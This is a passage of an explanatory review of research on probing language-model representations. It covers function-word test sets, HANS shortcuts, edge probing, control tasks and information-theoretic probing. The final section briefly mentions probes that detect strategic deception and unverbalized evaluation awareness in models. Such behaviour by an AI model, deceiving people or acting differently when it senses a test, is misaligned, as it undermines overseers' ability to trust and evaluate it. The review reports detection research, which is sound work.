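| Five inference sets | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

On average, language modeling beats the random encoder on the acceptability sets but does no better on the inference sets. Most of its gain on GLUE also came from an acceptability task, CoLA. Recognizing that "I talked about who I live" is odd takes some knowledge of "who", but that knowledge may not be enough to work out what follows from a sentence.

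Language modeling may also have benefited from familiar text. The language model was trained on one portion of the Billion Word Benchmark, and the original sentences for three of the acceptability sets came from the test portion. The researchers found no significant relationship between encoders' performance and how much vocabulary their pretraining data shared with the test sets (p = 0.39). This makes familiar words a less likely explanation, though the style of the text could still have helped.

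CCG's average depends heavily on the sentence-boundary set, the only one in which no function word changes. Across the other eight sets, CCG averages about 0.55, roughly one point above the random encoder, while NLI and language modeling both average about 0.59. So CCG pretraining clearly helps a network find where sentences end, but the evidence that it helps with function words is much weaker.

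### The inference sets partly measure skill at MNLI

The NLI encoder has an advantage on the inference sets because it was pretrained on MNLI. The researchers then trained the NLI model on top of it with the same data, and the altered sentences also came from MNLI. A higher score on negation could therefore come from better preparation for this kind of test in general.

The paper's appendix supports this concern. It lists each frozen encoder's score on ordinary MNLI questions after the NLI model had been trained. The random encoder scored 73.8 percent, behind only the encoder pretrained on MNLI (75.6) and ahead of language modeling (72.6) and CCG (69.6). Image captions came last, at 62.6. Across the eight encoders, these scores correlate at about 0.82 with the average on the five inference sets (again calculated from the published figures). Much of the difference between encoders on "function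 words" may just reflect how well the whole system does NLI.

The image-caption encoder does badly on prepositions and spatial words, but it also does badly on MNLI as a whole. Some of the harm from pretraining may therefore reflect a generally weaker encoder rather than a special problem with prepositions.

The negation set gives better evidence that NLI pretraining specifically helps with "not". The researchers divided the set into pairs that use "not" and pairs that use opposites such as "clean" and "dirty". On the pairs with "not", NLI pretraining raised accuracy from the random encoder's 0.43 to 0.53. On the pairs with opposites, both encoders scored 0.65. A general improvement at NLI would probably have helped with both kinds. Even so, 0.53 is far below the human score of 0.82, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.41.

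The NLI encoder's score of 0.68 on conjunctions is also hard to attribute to shared training data, because the conjunction set uses the acceptability format and sentences from another source. The score is some of the study's best evidence that NLI pretraining gives an encoder some knowledge of function words that carries over to a different kind of test.

### Small samples

The comparatives set has only 89 pairs. With accuracy near 0.5, the 95 percent margin of error from the choice of examples is about ten points either way. The seven pretrained encoders score between 0.45 and 0.56, so the set is too small to rank them reliably.

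Results also vary with the random starting weights. The researchers ran the random encoder five times, and the standard deviation was about one point on average and 2.3 points on comparatives. They didn't repeat the pretraining, so the variation between two encoders pretrained on the same task is unknown. They described language modeling, CCG and NLI as comparable overall, within the range of random variation, which seems right for a difference of about two points.

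Kim et al. suggested that the image-caption encoder's answers on prepositions differed so much from those of the other encoders because captions teach the physical sense of a preposition, as in "the boots end below the knee", but not the abstract sense, as in "her score is below sixty". Their analysis of "below" uses the least data of any in the paper. The word occurs 17 times in the preposition set, 11 times in the physical sense and 6 times in the abstract one. The image-caption and NLI encoders each got 7 of the 11 physical cases right. On the abstract cases, the NLI encoder got 3 right and the image-caption encoder got none.

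The idea is plausible, since a photograph rarely shows that an income is below the poverty level. But the two encoders differed in accuracy on only three abstract cases. If they were equally good, the same one would do better on all three a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers said only that the two senses "may partially explain" the difference, and they called the study exploratory. In the introduction to the June 2019 version, they warned that the differences between encoders were not always easy to interpret.

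### Two versions with different winners

The paper's main finding changed during the summer of 2019. In the June abstract, Kim and colleagues wrote that CCG pretraining "performs the best on average", and took this as a sign that knowledge of syntax helps with function words. The abstract of the August revision ranks language modeling first and describes CCG and NLI as comparable to each other.

The first version appeared in *Lexical and Computational Semantics* (2019), from the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its figures show how close the original result was. That version counted every test set equally, while the revision weighted the sets by size. Here are both methods applied to both versions:

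| Version | Weighting | Language modeling | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Every set equal | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| June | By size | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| August | Every set equal | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| August | By size | 0.62 | 0.60 |

In June, CCG led by less than one point, and weighting by size would have put language modeling just ahead. The original headline result therefore depended on the averaging method. In August, language modeling led under both methods, so the change in weighting can't fully explain the reversal.

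The data also changed between the June and August versions. The quantifier, spatial and comparative sets together shrank from 728 pairs to 569, and small cuts to the negation set brought the total from 3,710 examples to 3,544. In June, the frozen encoders scored between 0.18 and 0.38 on quantifiers, spatial words and comparatives, below the 0.46 to 0.49 from always giving the most common answer. In August, they scored between 0.40 and 0.65. On spatial words, language modeling went from six points behind CCG to nine points ahead. Scores on the four acceptability sets are identical in both versions.

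The online record for Kim and colleagues lists both versions but still displays the June abstract, so a reader who sees only that record will get the superseded result. The August figures are the ones to use, although the record gives no reason for the revision.

### HANS and the shortcuts that MNLI teaches

Three members of Kim's team also studied what models learn from MNLI itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models were using shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. They built a test set called HANS to detect these shortcuts. The workshop helped to fund the work, and in the acknowledgments they thank Van Durme, Bowman and the rest of the sentence representation team for comments.

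HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates and targets three shortcuts:

| Shortcut: assume that a sentence entails... | A pair where this fails |
|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

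Function words such as "by", "near" and "if" make these inferences fail. The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four did well on ordinary MNLI questions, but on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, they mostly scored below 10 percent, when guessing would give 50. BERT did somewhat better on some of these pairs. It correctly rejected the clause after "if" in 49 percent of cases, but it always accepted the other clause, concluding from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76 percent on a sample of HANS, and did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

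The training data probably encouraged this behavior. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. BERT never got the simplest reversals right, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", even though other research had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy's group concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference.

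The same problem could affect Kim's five inference sets, because every model tested on them had learned NLI from MNLI. A low score on prepositions might mean that the encoder lost information about the preposition, or that the NLI model on top never learned to use it.

When McCoy's group added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8 percent, most of the models did very well on HANS. A model that ignores word order still failed where the order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. But its improvement on HANS didn't always extend to sentence types left out of the added data. In one test, the added examples included passive sentences where the inference fails but none where it holds. BERT then got every valid passive inference wrong, probably because it had learned to reject all passives.

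## What each word's vector encodes: Tenney et al. 2019

Kim's inference sets tested each encoder together with an NLI model, whereas Tenney and colleagues tested the word vectors directly. They wanted to know how much more an encoder's vector for a word, computed from the whole sentence, reveals about the word's role in it than a vector for the word alone.

### How edge probing works

They called the method edge probing because it treats a linguistic analysis as a graph and tests one labeled edge at a time. An edge either links two spans, each made of one or more neighboring words, or labels a single span.

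The paper's main example comes from semantic role labeling, the task of working out who did what to whom. The two spans are "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the correct label is A1, the role of whatever undergoes the action. The test has four steps:

1. The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for each word.
2. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, which here means one for "eat" and three for "strawberry ice cream".
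3. The probe shrinks each vector $e_i$ to 256 numbers and pools each span into a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i a_i e_i$. It learns the weights $a_i$, which add up to 1.
4. A small two-layer network takes both pooled vectors and gives each possible label its own probability.

The spans come from human annotations, so the probe only has to label them, not find them.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it gets about the other words must come from those vectors. Some labels don't require context. A probe could label this example from the words in the spans alone, since ice cream doesn't eat anything. The researchers therefore trained a second probe, the lexical baseline, on vectors that each encoder computes without context. The difference between the two probes' scores measures how much context added.

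### Eight tasks and four encoders

The researchers reported F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of correct labels that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A probe with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall, for instance, scores 72. There are eight kinds of task, two of which use two datasets each:

| Task | What the probe predicts | ELMo lexical baseline | ELMo | Gain | BERT-large |
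|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Noun, verb and so on | 90.4 | 96.7 | +6.3 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | +15.4 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical link, e.g. subject | 80.4 | 93.9 | +13.6 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | Person, organization and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | +3.5 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | +16.0 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | +8.7 | 91.4 |
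| Coreference (Winograd) | The same, for difficult pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, set 1 | Properties such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | +4.7 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, set 2 | The same | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 | 84.1 |
| Relations | Cause and effect, for example | 55.7 | 77.8 | +22.1 | 82.4 |
| Average | | 75.4 | 84.4 | +9.1 | 87.3 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

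CoVe and GPT were the other two encoders. CoVe came from a translation system, and GPT was OpenAI's 2018 language model, which reads from left to right. All the encoders stayed frozen, including BERT. These are their averages:

| Encoder | Pretraining | Lexical baseline | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | English–German translation | 69.1 | 78.1 | 9.0 |
| ELMo | Language modeling, news | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 |
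| GPT | Language modeling, books | 73.0 | 84.4 | 11.4 |
| BERT, 12 layers | Language modeling, books and Wikipedia | 75.1 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| BERT, 24 layers (BERT-large) | The same | 75.2 | 87.3 | 12.1 |

ELMo, which was trained on language modeling, beats CoVe, which was trained on translation, by 6.3 points. Their lexical baselines also differ by 6.3 points, so on average ELMo's whole advantage was already present in its context-free word vectors. CoVe may also have scored lower because the probe used only its top layer. For BERT-large, a learned mixture of all the layers scored 87.3, compared with 84.2 for the top layer joined to the word vectors.

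### Is it really syntax more than semantics?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context adds more information about syntax than about semantics. The best evidence comes from the semantic-role task. ELMo beat the lexical baseline by 19.0 points on core roles such as agent, which follow the grammar closely, but by only 8.8 on other roles such as purpose and cause. The baseline scored 73.6 on core roles and 75.4 on the others, so both groups had about the same room to improve.

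Relation classification doesn't fit this pattern. Its designers meant it to require semantic reasoning, yet it has the largest gain in the table, 22.1 points. In one test sentence, "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the probe receives the vectors for "burst" and "pressure" and has to identify the relation as cause and effect. The researchers suspected that the probe could get the answer from the word "caused". When they added a bag of words, an unordered record of the words in the sentence, to the lexical baseline, it captured more than 70 percent of the gain from ELMo.

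So most of the 22.1 points may only show that the vector for "burst" contains some information about "caused". That makes the result much less damaging to the conclusion. It also shows that calling a task "semantic" doesn't establish what information a probe needs to solve it.

The other semantic tasks have problems too. The Winograd set has about 1,800 training targets, compared with 2.1 million for parts of speech. Its margin of error is about three points, so a change of −0.8 is indistinguishable from zero. Small datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because the relations set has only 6,900 targets.

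The conclusion also fits ELMo better than BERT-large. BERT-large scores 15.7 points above its own lexical baseline on OntoNotes coreference and 15.2 above it on dependencies. Its gains on the two proto-role sets are still small, at 6.2 and 2.5 points.

### Nearby words and untrained weights

To find out how far away the useful context was, the researchers added a small trainable network to ELMo's lexical baseline that also took in one word on each side. This closed 72 percent of the gap between the baseline and the full ELMo. Using two words on each side closed 79 percent, and on constituents it matched ELMo. Much of the benefit of context is therefore available from a word's immediate neighbors. However, the small network had an advantage because it was trained on the task's labels, while ELMo stayed frozen.

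ELMo did better than the window networks over long distances. On dependencies, its F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the window networks' performance fell quickly with distance.

Comparing ELMo with a version that had random weights separated the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. The random version clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of the full model's gain over that baseline, and the architecture for the rest.

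### Does BERT work through a pipeline?

Older language software often worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the grammar, then handling meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to look for a similar order in BERT's layers. One of their measures was the expected layer. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta^{(l)}$ from adding layer $l$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by improvement:

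$$\mathbb{E}[l] = \frac{\sum_l l \cdot \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_l \Delta^{(l)}}$$

If layer 2 adds four points and layer 7 adds one, the expected layer is $(2 \times 4 + 7 \times 1)/5 = 3$.

The probes solved the tasks in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences didn't always follow this order. In one about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto a place and then, with more layers, an organization (the team).

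Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. Some tasks involve words that are farther apart, and long-distance examples tend to need higher layers whatever the task. For examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But if a dataset has only long dependencies and short entity names, the order reverses. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. Some of those mixes were extreme, and seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but it depends heavily on the dataset.

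Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further, concluding that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe also accounted for word position, training round and random seed, and they found stronger regularities than layer depth.

The rough order has still appeared in many other models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports it for Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, though the information is spread across the layers more than the peaks suggest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) covers 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 and finds syntax in the early layers, meaning in the middle layers and discourse in the late layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partially confirms that syntax comes before semantics, using geometric methods instead of trained probes.

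### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it may succeed by learning the task on its own. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. No encoder learns these tags in pretraining, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

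| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score similarly on the real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe can memorize almost anything, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. The edge probe also has hidden layers, so the same concern applies to its raw scores. It applies less to the gains over the lexical baseline, because the baseline can memorize words just as easily.

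Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected limiting the probe's power. Different sentences practically never produce identical BERT vectors, so in principle someone could reconstruct a sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and the best probe is the one that extracts the most. On this view, memorization is a normal part of knowing a language. Encoders can still differ in how easy the information is to extract, which Pimentel and colleagues left for others to measure.

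They also estimated how much BERT adds to context-free word vectors in 11 languages. The largest gain on dependency labels was 12 percent, in English. The English labels have 4.48 bits of uncertainty, which falls to 1.00 given the context-free vectors and 0.45 given BERT. The 0.55-bit difference is 12 percent of the original uncertainty and more than half of what remained with the context-free vectors.

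*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another problem with control tasks. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags even though other tests indicated that the probe itself learned little. This casts doubt on the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract information from vectors. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends them in batches, and after each batch they both retrain the same probe to help encode the next one. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining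 batches take few bits. A probe that needs many examples requires more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate.

This measure is useful in a case where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's context-free layer, a probe scored 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones, which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. However, the real tags took only 173 kilobits to send, while the random ones took 302.

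Voita and Titov then repeated seven of Tenney's tasks. These are some of the code lengths, in kilobits, using ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Task | Context-free vectors | Random ELMo | Trained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained encoder does best on every task, which supports the finding that pretraining matters more than architecture. The split between syntax and semantics also partly holds. Context shortens the code by 58 percent for dependencies and 50 percent for constituents, but by only 15 percent for coreference. Relations are again the exception, with a 45 percent reduction.

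### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A model may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related test, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent when the model started from random word vectors, and guessing would give 50 percent.

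Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted information from BERT's vectors to test more directly whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions in the vectors that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

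| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Both properties are easy to decode, but only removing part of speech hurts BERT's predictions. BERT may already have used the phrase information in earlier layers. In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered the score by about 0.8 points, which is still very little. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so some of the information may have remained.

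Elazar's group also tried the deletion at each layer. With the word visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although the pipeline account places part-of-speech tagging in the early layers. They used the smaller BERT, so the comparison with the original study isn't exact.

This objection is more serious for the pipeline claim than for the first edge-probing paper. In that paper, Tenney and colleagues asked what the vectors contain, which is what anyone who feeds frozen vectors to another model needs to know. But finding out how BERT itself arrives at a prediction requires an intervention like Elazar's.

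### Probing large language models

Researchers still use probes to study grammar. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from a large language model's vector for the final period. But many probes now detect properties of the model's own behavior. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites work on detecting strategic deception and on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its answer will be right.

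How powerful a probe should be is still an open question. In one setting of that study, where a model reasons at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76, so using only the linear probe would have understated the signal. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Later work also uses control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can predict which intermediate states in a model's reasoning will lead to a solution. States at some positions lead to solutions more often than states at others, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls,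 by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

A control of this kind rules out only the shortcut its designers thought of. This limitation matters for probes that detect truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate true from false statements with 94 percent accuracy. But *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some earlier truth probes failed on negated statements and may have detected something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. It therefore prioritizes performance on new kinds of data.

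That test is hard to pass. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes for detecting when a model has registered, but not written, that it is being tested. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. A different probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below chance on another.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses also persists, though its size depends heavily on the model. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares how well models handle syntax in their behavior with how well a probe can recover it from their internal vectors. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.573 for behavior and 0.812 for the probe, while Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.562 and 0.604.
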